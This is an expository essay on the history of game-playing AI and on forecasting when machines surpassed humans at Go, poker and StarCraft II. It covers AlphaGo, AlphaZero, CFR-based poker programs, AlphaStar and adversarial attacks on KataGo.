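AlphaGo, built by the Google-owned company DeepMind, kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability, which the search used to choose which moves to explore. The value network provided the evaluation function that Go had lacked. It estimated who would win from a position, so the search could evaluate that position without playing the game to the end.

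DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts. The network then played against versions of itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. *AlphaGo tutorial slides* reports that the improved network beat the original in 80 percent of games. It played at about amateur 3 dan without any search, close to the level Zen had reached with a full search a few years earlier.

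The value network learned from 30 million games of self-play. Training adjusted it to reduce the squared error between its estimate for each position and the game's actual result. According to the slides, the network was the first strong evaluation function for Go, and people had previously thought one impossible.

To choose a move, AlphaGo repeatedly moved down a tree of possible moves, favoring those that had done well so far, had a high probability according to the policy network, and had not yet been tried often. When it reached a new position, the policy network assigned probabilities to the moves available there. AlphaGo then evaluated the position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout, and used this to update every position on the way back up. When the search ended, it played the move it had examined most often.

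An example with invented numbers shows why it helped to have both networks. If the policy network left five moves worth considering at each turn, the tree would shrink from 10^360 to about 10^105 end points. If the program considered all 250 moves but the value network let it stop after 20 plies, the tree would have about 10^48 end points. With both networks, it would have about 10^14. AlphaGo did not rule out moves or stop at a fixed depth, and it examined only a small part of even the reduced tree.

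In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, 5–0. Six years earlier Fan had beaten MoGo 2–1 on a 9×9 board. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. If the two had been equally good, AlphaGo would still have had a 19 percent chance of winning at least four of the five games, so the match alone couldn't show that AlphaGo was superhuman. The evidence became stronger in May 2017, when a newer version beat Ke Jie 3–0. Ke was then ranked first in the world, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. So 2016 is a good date for AI reaching top-human level in Go, and 2017 for superhuman play.

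### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

AlphaGo still needed human games for its initial training. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, started with random moves and learned only from self-play, using no human knowledge of Go except the rules. It also replaced AlphaGo's two networks with one that produced both move probabilities and an estimate of who would win, and it stopped using playouts.

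The training worked because a tree search usually found better moves than the network alone. The program ran this search at each position in its self-play games, then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of the game. The next search used the improved network, so it found better moves again.

AlphaZero dropped the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi lack this symmetry. It also allowed for draws and used the same search settings for every game, apart from the amount of randomness it added for exploration. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. The Go copy beat the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

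AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, winning 28 and losing none. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. AlphaZero overtook the comparison program in shogi after less than two hours of training, in chess after four hours and in Go after eight. Shogi took less time than chess although its game tree is about 10^103 times larger, so the training times did not follow tree size. They are only a rough measure of difficulty, because the comparison programs were not equally strong for their games.

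Go's rules have some advantages for neural networks. AlphaGo's networks detected the same local patterns everywhere on the board, which suits a game where the rules are the same at every point and captures depend on neighbouring points. Silver and colleagues considered chess and shogi less suitable because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Go was harder than chess for programs with hand-written evaluation functions, but not obviously harder for programs that learned to evaluate positions, a difference that a forecaster in 1997 couldn't have inferred from the branching factor.

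### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Many forecasts for Go were too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. Chen wrote in 2002 that programs were unlikely in the foreseeable future to match the way strong players read positions, but that a breakthrough might not be far off. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and helped invent Monte Carlo tree search, guessed that beating humans would take about ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years later.

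Darren Cook erred in the other direction, expecting a program to beat John Tromp, an amateur 2-dan, about a year too early. The two had a $1,000 bet on it. Tromp won the deciding match against The Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010, but lost a rerun against Zen 3–1 in January 2012.

Miles Brundage argued in the 2016 essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's win over Lee was less surprising than it looked, because the ratings of Go programs had been rising and DeepMind had used far more hardware than earlier teams. In *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), he had proposed that forecasters account for hardware, better algorithms and human effort when they extrapolate.

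Readers can check the trend against the table of match records, which shows when programs first beat a professional of 8 or 9 dan at various handicaps and includes AlphaGo's win for comparison. The table omits the many games that programs lost at the same handicaps.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun | 7 stones |
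| December 2011 | Zen | Tei Meiko | 6 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 stones |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | none |
| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi | 3 stones |
| July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-yeon | 2 stones |
| Late 2016 | Zen | Cho Chikun | none |

From August 2008 to March 2012, the handicap fell from nine stones to four. At that rate, programs would have won games without a handicap by early 2015, slightly before AlphaGo did. But from March 2012 to March 2016, excluding AlphaGo, the handicap fell by only one more stone. Programs would have reached even games in about 2028 at that slower rate, or in 2020 at the average rate for the whole period. The trend therefore gave a date close to the real one only if a forecaster ignored the years after March 2012. Coulom's guess in 2014 that it would take ten years was reasonable.

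AlphaGo was also a clear jump ahead of its competitors. In the month it beat Lee, the best other programs still needed a handicap of about three stones against a 9-dan professional, a bigger gap than they had closed in the previous four years.

Hardware explains only part of the jump. AlphaGo ran on about 1,200 processors against Fan, along with graphics chips for its networks. But MoGo had used a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores in 2008 and needed nine stones to win. Zen's later results also suggest that the networks mattered more than the number of machines. In August 2016, running without a value network, Zen lost to Zhou with a two-stone handicap. Later that year, on a single server with four graphics chips, it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun. Brundage's point about spending is more convincing for training than for the matches. DeepMind used 50 graphics chips for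 a week to train the value network alone, and AlphaZero's self-play used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips.

The ideas behind AlphaGo developed much more gradually than its results. Monte Carlo tree search was ten years old, and TD-Gammon had learned an evaluation function from self-play in the 1990s. According to University of Alberta course notes, DeepMind and a group in Edinburgh had also independently trained networks to predict expert Go moves before AlphaGo's matches. Anyone following this research closely had reason to expect faster progress in 2015, but the handicap results did not yet show it.

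### Programs that beat KataGo

By the usual standard, Go programs have been superhuman since 2017. A later program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. However, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat such programs without playing Go well, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

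Researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights. Training it took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary then won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that made KataGo much stronger than the best humans. However, the adversary lost to human amateurs.

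The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

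People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine stones, an advantage that would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, winning none of 50 games against one of the new versions. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against that version at a higher search setting. It still used a ring, in a slightly different way.

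In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough defences would work. They first attacked newer versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. One new adversary won 56 percent of games against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another used a completely different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rules forbid it to recapture.

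For their second defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The final version usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary with less than 5 percent as much training beat it 81 percent of the time at a moderate search setting. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models. It was also vulnerable to the ring trick, so the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that makes such positions matter.

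This also complicates the argument that hidden information is the main obstacle to self-play. Go has no hidden information, and in theory self-play should converge to unbeatable play. Yet amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The theory assumes idealised training, but real programs train on only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

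Something similar happened with HandTalk, a much weaker program. In 1995 it beat two of three young Go champions who gave it a 13-stone handicap. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave it 17 stones and won, after spending many games looking for its mistakes. AlphaGo's opponents had no copy to practise against, so their matches could not show whether it had a similar weakness. "Superhuman" is still a fair description of how Go programs do against people who play normally, but a person who has learned the ring trick may be able to beat them without being a professional.

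## Poker and hidden cards

Players of checkers, chess and Go can see the whole board, while poker players act without knowing each other's cards. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, has about 3 × 10^17 possible states, fewer than checkers. Yet no program won a meaningful match against professionals until 2008. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) attributes the slow progress to hidden information, not lack of effort.

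In Texas hold'em each player gets two private cards. The dealer then turns up five public cards, first three together and then two one at a time. Players bet before the first public cards appear and again after each deal. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the other player's bet) or raise (increase the bet). If nobody folds, the pot goes to whoever can make the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the public ones. Bets have fixed sizes in limit poker, while in no-limit poker a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

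### Why ordinary search fails

A chess program can estimate what each position is worth and pick the move that leads to the best one. Brown and Sandholm (2019) use rock-paper-scissors to show why this method fails when something is hidden. Suppose the first player chooses in secret and the second player chooses afterwards. If the second player picks each option a third of the time, then rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero to the first player. A program that looks one move ahead could therefore play rock every time, and it would then lose every game to an opponent who switches to paper. The method fails because the value of each position at the end of the search depends on how often the program chooses each option.

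Poker players have to bluff for the same reason. Suppose the pot holds $100 and one round of betting is left. Ann's hand is equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and Bob has a middling hand that beats only the worthless one. Ann can bet $50 or check, which means not betting. If she bets, Bob can call or fold.

If Ann bets only with the strong hand, Bob should always fold. Ann wins the $100 pot half the time, averaging $50. If Ann bets with every hand, Bob should always call, so Ann wins $150 with the strong hand and loses $50 with the weak one, which also averages $50. Ann does better by always betting the strong hand and bluffing with a third of the weak ones. One bet in four is then a bluff. If Bob calls, he wins $150 one time in four and loses $50 the other three times, so he averages $0, the same as if he folds. Ann averages about $67 whatever Bob does.

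Bob should call two-thirds of the time. A bluff then wins $100 a third of the time and loses $50 otherwise, which averages zero, the same as checking.

A program that examined only Ann's weak hand would therefore find betting and checking equally good, and could not work out that it should bluff exactly a third of the time. The right frequency depends on what Ann does with the strong hand and on how the earlier betting went. If her earlier bets had made a strong hand three times as likely as a weak one, she should bluff with every weak hand, because one in four of her bets would still be a bluff. The size of the bet matters too. If Ann bets $100, she should bluff with half of the weak hands and Bob should call half of the time.

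### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most strong poker programs find these frequencies with counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It is a form of self-play that keeps a running total, called regret, for each action. The regret for action a after T rounds is

R(a) = Σ [v_t(a) − v_t], summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

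where v_t(a) is what the action would have earned in round t and v_t is what the program's actual mix of actions earned on average. In the next round, the program drops every action whose regret is zero or less and chooses among the others in proportion to their regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.

Ann's weak hand in the example shows how this works. In the first round both players act at random, so Ann bluffs half of the time and Bob calls half of the time. A bluff is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, a check is worth nothing, and Ann's mix of the two is worth $12.50. The regret is therefore +12.5 for bluffing and −12.5 for checking, so Ann always bluffs in the second round. But half of Ann's bets in the first round were bluffs, so Bob always calls in the second. Bluffing loses $50, which adds 50 to the regret for checking and nothing to that for bluffing. The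 totals are now 12.5 for bluffing and 37.5 for checking, so Ann bluffs a quarter of the time in the third round.

The frequencies keep changing, but their averages over all rounds approach one-third for Ann's bluffs and two-thirds for Bob's calls. In a full game, the program keeps separate regrets for each information set and weights them by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices were to lead there. The weighting is called counterfactual because it supposes that the program itself had tried to get there.

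In any two-player zero-sum game, CFR's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. CFR therefore kept simple self-play from cycling through strategies without settling on one in games with hidden information, at least in theory and for games small enough to work through. It also used much less memory than the best earlier methods, whose memory needs quadruple when the number of information sets doubles, while CFR's only double. Zinkevich and colleagues used it to solve simplified versions of limit hold'em with 10^12 states, a hundred times more than the previous record.

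### Limit hold'em

The University of Alberta's program Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. The full game was still too large to solve. Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer had written in 1997 that people would probably never solve full-scale poker.

Bowling and colleagues did so for two-player limit hold'em in January 2015, with a program called Cepheus. They used a faster version of CFR that, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a hobbyist named Oskari Tammelin had discovered. Its main change is to reset negative regrets to zero after each round, so an action that did badly early on can return as soon as it proves useful, without first offsetting a large negative total. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days.

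Researchers measure poker results per hand, in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 a good margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. A perfect opponent could win at most 0.986 on average against Cepheus. Even someone who played perfectly against it for twelve hours a day for 70 years could not reliably show that it was beatable, so Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved.

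Polaris beat people without being nearly this good. A perfect opponent could have won 235 from the 2008 version, although Cepheus, which does not try to exploit mistakes, won only about 22. As in checkers, programs beat strong humans years before anyone solved the game.

### Abstraction and subgame solving

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10^160 decision points, compared with 3 × 10^14 in the limit game. That is too many for CFR to visit even once, so programmers used abstraction: they solved a smaller game that resembles the real one. They allowed only a few bet sizes, since betting $101 is almost the same as betting $100, and they grouped similar hands, such as king-high and queen-high flushes.

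This worked badly against good players. A program that knows only how to respond to bets of $100 and $200 has to treat a bet of $150 as one of those, and an opponent can take advantage of the error. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 0.091 big blinds per hand. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that four other programs of this kind, including top entries from the 2016 computer championship, could each lose more than 3 big blinds per hand to an opponent who knew their strategies, which is more than they would lose by folding every hand.

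The solution was to calculate a more detailed strategy during play for the situation that had actually come up. Researchers call this subgame solving. The difficulty is that, as with Ann's bluffs, the right strategy in one part of the game depends on the rest of it. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how their program Libratus dealt with this:

1. Before the match, Libratus used CFR to solve a simplified version of the whole game. The result, called the blueprint, was detailed for the first two betting rounds and rough for the last two.
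2. When play reached the third round, Libratus looked up roughly how much the opponent could expect to win from there with each possible hand, according to the blueprint.
3. It then solved the rest of the hand in more detail, with one added rule. The opponent could either play on against the new strategy or take the amount from step 2. If two kings were worth $300 under the blueprint, for example, the new strategy had to hold them to about $300 or less, and likewise for every other hand.
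4. If the opponent bet an amount that was missing from the calculation, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that bet included.

The rule in step 3 matters because the simpler approach assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, and an opponent can exploit that assumption. Brown and Sandholm compared the two approaches on three small poker games where they could calculate the worst possible loss exactly. In one game, the simpler approach raised that loss from 41 to 397, while the safer one cut it to 10. In another, the simpler approach did best. In a separate test, solving again after an unexpected bet cut the worst loss from 1,465 to 119.

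DeepStack, which researchers in Alberta and Prague developed independently, had no blueprint and solved part of the game again at every decision. Early in a hand, it could not calculate to the end, so it looked a few actions ahead and used a neural network to estimate the rest. The network takes the public cards, the pot size and the probability of each hand that either player might hold, and gives a value for every hand, whereas a chess evaluation function gives a single number. The researchers trained it on about 11 million random poker situations they had already solved. With only a few bet sizes allowed, each calculation covered about 10^7 decision points and took under five seconds on one graphics card.

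### DeepStack and Libratus against professionals

Luck makes no-limit results very hard to judge. Over 80,000 hands, Claudico lost by almost twice the margin professionals consider good, and even that did not show for certain who was better. The DeepStack team therefore used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result came from the luck of the cards or the program's own random choices and subtracts it. This luck averages out to zero in the long run, so removing it does not favour either side. In DeepStack's matches, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85 percent, which is equivalent to playing about 44 times as many hands.

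DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. It won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after correcting for luck. Both figures are far too large to be chance, but the opponents were not the strongest available. The organisers accepted players who described themselves as professionals, and Brown and Sandholm point out that these players did not specialise in the two-player game. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands the organisers had asked for, and only the top three won prize money, so most had little reason to play their best. DeepStack beat the 11 who finished by 394 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

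Libratus faced a harder test in January 2017. Four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days and shared $200,000, divided mostly according to how well each did. Libratus beat all four individually and won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The probability of a result like this by luck was about 0.0002. The professionals could look for weaknesses throughout the match, but each night Libratus worked out responses to some of the bet sizes they had used most and added them to its blueprint.

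DeepStack was arguably the first program to beat professionals, and Libratus the first to beat the best players. The two results came only weeks apart, so January 2017 is a reasonable date for superhuman play. Much of Libratus's strength came from subgame solving. Its blueprint alone roughly tied with the best earlier program, losing by 8 with a margin of error of 15, but Libratus beat the same program by 63 when it used subgame solving.

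### How much information the cards hide

The huge number of decision points in no-limit hold'em comes mostly from bet sizes, which both players can see. Only the private cards are hidden. A player has one of 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 possible hands, and the opponent has one of 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 from the remaining cards. That makes about 1.6 million joint deals, which a computer can easily hold in memory.

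Subgame solving depends on this small number. To decide how often Ann should bluff, a program has to consider every hand that Ann or Bob could hold and how each would play it. DeepStack's network could take in the probabilities of all these hands, and Libratus could compare the old and new value of each one. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, found that such methods are impractical in Fog of War chess, where a program might have to consider 10^18 positions at once. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, make the same point about Stratego, which has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces. To predict which methods will work, a forecaster therefore has to ask how much information a game hides, as well as whether it hides any.

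Limit and no-limit hold'em have the same hidden information, but no-limit has more legal moves. Programs beat professionals at limit in 2008 and at no-limit about eight years later. This comparison supports the usual explanation better than most comparisons between different board games do. Some of the gap may be due to researchers' priorities, though, because the annual computer championship began in 2006 with limit hold'em and many groups concentrated on it.

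The effect of hidden information is harder to estimate. AI beat humans at limit hold'em at least twelve years after checkers, although limit hold'em has fewer states. But Bowling and colleagues date the serious work on it to the early 2000s, about five years before a match win. In checkers, Chinook also took five years from its first version to the world title. No-limit hold'em is close in size to Go, which has about 10^170 positions, and Libratus won only ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Hidden cards required a new kind of algorithm, but once researchers had it, poker didn't take much longer than comparable games without hidden information.

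### Six players

Poker with three or more players should have been much harder in theory, because an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing. Facebook AI illustrated this with a game in which each player places a lemonade stand on a ring and tries to be far from the others. With three players, any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. But one player might choose the arrangement at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and take 12, while another chooses 1, 5 and 9 and takes 1. They end up next to each other even though each followed an equilibrium. CFR is also no longer guaranteed to find an equilibrium in poker with three or more players.

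Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, nevertheless beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019, about two years after Libratus. They stopped aiming for an equilibrium and aimed instead to beat people. Pluribus still used CFR to compute a blueprint and improved on it during play.

The main practical problem was that each extra player makes the rest of the hand exponentially larger, so Pluribus could not calculate to the end as Libratus had. Instead, it stopped early and assumed that each player would continue with either the blueprint or one of three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. Allowing for these different continuations discourages one-sided strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock looks bad once the search lets the opponent switch to paper. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) estimated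 that stopping early reduced the computing power and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000.

Pluribus also needed little computing power. Its blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, which would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus had used around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where both programs were developed. Better algorithms had cut the computation more than a thousandfold even though six-player poker is the harder game, so a lack of computing power cannot explain why AI beat humans at it later.

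In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. After the correction for luck, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. That was just statistically significant under the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used, but would have narrowly missed significance under the more common two-sided test. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. If Pluribus had been no better than its opponents, it would have done this well in both experiments only about once in 2,500 tries. This is good evidence that it was better than them, though weaker than the evidence for Libratus.

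Pluribus succeeded at six-player poker even though the players can hold about 1.5 × 10^18 combinations of private cards, as many as the positions that make these methods impractical in Fog of War chess. Poker hands have a simple structure because only their ranking matters at the showdown, so a program can sort them by strength instead of comparing every combination. Zhang and Sandholm say Pluribus would not have been feasible without shortcuts specific to poker. The amount of hidden information is a better guide to when AI won than its mere presence, but its structure also matters.

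The missing guarantee probably mattered so little because poker gives players few ways to gang up on each other. The rules forbid collusion, players cannot make deals, and most usually fold early, which often leaves only two in the hand. A strategy that is hard to exploit in two-player poker can therefore do well at a table of six. CFR also learns to avoid clearly bad actions in games with any number of players, even when it does not find an equilibrium.

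Brown and Sandholm had already built Libratus and could reuse its methods, so the two-year gap measures how long it took to extend a working program. It does not show how long six-player poker would have taken from scratch, or how machines would do in a game where players gain by forming alliances.

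## StarCraft II and simultaneous play in real time

In StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game from Blizzard, both players give orders continuously instead of taking turns as in poker, and neither can see most of what the other is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018, and a version with stricter limits outranked 99.8 percent of ranked players in 2019. But no program has clearly surpassed the best professionals on fair terms, so StarCraft II, unlike Go and poker, has no date for superhuman play.

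### What the game adds

Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Workers gather the resources needed for more workers, buildings, soldiers and new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. Fog of war hides any part of the map outside the sight range of a player's units and buildings, so players send out scouts.

A typical StarCraft II game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues count about 10^26 possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go. Most of these come from combining choices. A player with 50 units can select about 10^15 different groups of them, and AlphaStar could send a group to any of 65,536 points on the map.

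The figure of 10^26 possible actions greatly overstates the difficulty, because many of them have nearly the same effect, such as sending a soldier to one point or to the point beside it. AlphaStar also never had to compare them all, because it chose the type of action first, then the units, then the target, each from far fewer options.

Real-time play made search difficult. A program has only a fraction of a second to respond, and it cannot accurately predict what an unseen opponent will do next. AlphaStar's neural network therefore chose each action directly, without searching during the game.

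Earlier programs had done badly despite attention from researchers, who had held competitions for programs that play the original StarCraft since about 2010. According to Vinyals and colleagues, none of these programs had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player, although some could take tens of thousands of actions per minute or see the whole map at once.

### Why players have to be unpredictable

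Simultaneous moves require randomness for the same reason that hidden cards do. Suppose each player must choose one of three opening plans: attack early, fortify, or expand the economy. Fortifying always beats an early attack, an early attack beats expanding 80 percent of the time, and expanding beats fortifying 70 percent of the time. In this invented example, an opponent can beat any plan that a player always uses.

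In this example, the equilibrium is to expand 50 percent of the time, fortify 30 percent and attack early 20 percent. Against that mix, every plan wins half of its games. An early attack, for instance, wins 80 percent of the games in which the opponent expands, none in which the opponent fortifies and half of those in which both attack, or 50 percent overall.

In StarCraft II, fog of war probably matters more than simultaneous moves. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so players who could see the whole map could start responding to each other's choices almost immediately. Fog can hide an opening plan until a scout finds it, and by then it may be too late to build the right defence.

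### How AlphaStar learned

Vinyals and colleagues first trained a network for each race to predict what people did in 971,000 recorded games by players in about the top 22 percent. Each network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, which helped it learn many different openings. They then refined the networks on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84 percent of ranked players.

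The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Human games remained important because an agent was unlikely to discover some strategies by chance. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, since using them well takes thousands of precise steps. So training penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play, and sometimes rewarded it for following an opening from a human game.

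In a smaller experiment, an agent that used human data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540. An agent trained without any human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent.

Self-play also led to cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors, because agents forgot how to beat older versions of themselves. In another of the small experiments, an agent trained by self-play alone was rated almost as highly as one that also trained against past versions. But the self-play agent's win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged only 46 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the other agent.

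To prevent this, Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents together in what they called a league:

- Three main agents, one for each race, tried to beat everyone. They played about a third of their games against each other's current versions and most of the rest against saved versions of agents in the league.
- Three main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole league.

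The exploiters did not have to play well against every opponent. Training regularly reset them to the network trained to imitate humans, so that they would find new weaknesses.

Main agents played difficult opponents more often. The probability of playing a saved opponent was proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly to favour difficult ones. With p = 2, an agent would be 25 times as likely to play an opponent it beats half the time as one it beats 90 percent of the time.

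Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agents' rating in the small experiments from 1,540 to 1,824. The full league trained for 44 days with 32 of Google's specialised chips per agent and saved almost 900 versions of its agents. These formed about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only around 200 made up entirely of main agents. Part of the difference is because the league had more exploiters than main agents, but the main agents still seem to have improved without going in circles.

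### The matches against TLO and MaNa

An earlier version of AlphaStar, which played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, beat two professionals in December 2018. The first was Dario Wünsch (TLO), who normally played Zerg. A week later it beat Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), whom DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes as one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

DeepMind announced both results on 24 January 2019, and MaNa played another game live that day. This time AlphaStar could see only one part of the map in detail at a time and had to move a camera around, as people do. MaNa found a weakness in how AlphaStar managed its units and won.

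AlphaStar was probably better than MaNa under the December conditions, since a player would beat an equally good opponent 5–0 only 3 percent of the time. But the professionals faced a different agent in every game, so they could not use what they learned about one agent's habits against the next. The conditions also gave AlphaStar advantages in speed and vision.

### Speed and the camera

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. AlphaStar averaged about 280 in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

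But the averages are misleading because many human actions have no effect on the game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recordings and found that MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he switched rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. TLO used rapid-fire keys. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, when every action could matter.

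Korzekwa then measured the fastest five-second bursts during combat. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case of one exceeding about 450. AlphaStar reached at least nearly 500 in every game against MaNa, without wasting clicks. These figures are approximate because Korzekwa judged which actions counted as combat, but the gap is large enough to have affected the results.

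AlphaStar also saw the whole map at once, except what the fog hid, so it could control several battles without spending actions on moving a camera. DeepMind reported that a version with a camera became almost as strong in internal tests, but this was the version that lost to MaNa.

The agent that lost had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not have been the reason. Agents with about that much training had lost 94 percent of their games against the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa thought the most likely causes were too little training and difficulty with the camera, but considered it possible that all the agents had weaknesses people could find within a few games.

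### The 2019 ladder result

For its next test, DeepMind trained new agents for all three races and consulted professionals about fair limits. These agents had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. They played under anonymous accounts on the ladder, Blizzard's online ranking system, against European players who had agreed to take part.

The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* reported that these ratings put the program above 99.8 percent of active players and in Grandmaster, the top league.

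That is excellent play, but not superhuman. The comparison group had about 90,000 players, so 0.2 percent is around 180 people. TLO's rating was about 6,336. The formula that Vinyals and colleagues used predicts that the Protoss agent would win about 46 percent of games against TLO, the Terran agent 31 percent and the Zerg agent 19 percent. Each final agent's rating was based on only 30 games.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that the anonymous games did not show how AlphaStar would do against people who knew its habits. This gap is important given how amateurs learned to beat KataGo. Korzekwa saw recordings of games in which players believed they had met AlphaStar. The suspected agent sometimes trapped its own units behind its buildings or kept using a plan that was clearly failing. MaNa said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

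Unlike human players, AlphaStar still received a list of units and their exact properties instead of an image, and it could select any group of units directly. TLO thought the new conditions were very fair, but he had advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper.

In a small experiment, allowing AlphaStar's agents more actions during training made them slightly worse, so speed was not AlphaStar's only strength. Vinyals and colleagues suggested that faster agents might spend more effort on small tactics and less on finding new strategies. But the agents in the experiment played other programs, so it could not measure how much speed helps against people.

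### After AlphaStar

As of late 2026, no later program appears to have beaten the best StarCraft II professionals under comparable limits. In January and February 2019, Korzekwa surveyed 20 people, mostly friends and colleagues, about when an agent limited to human speed and the screen view would be clearly superhuman. Their median forecast was two years. No such agent appeared in that time, but David Silver, one of AlphaStar's lead researchers, said in 2019 that DeepMind might not take the work further. The long wait may therefore reflect a lack of effort more than the difficulty of the game.

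Recent language models have not filled the gap either. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each model one hour to write a program that plays Brood War, an expansion of the original StarCraft. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7 percent of their games against three of the strongest human-written programs. The benchmark did not test how well an AI could learn to play, and no people played in the games.

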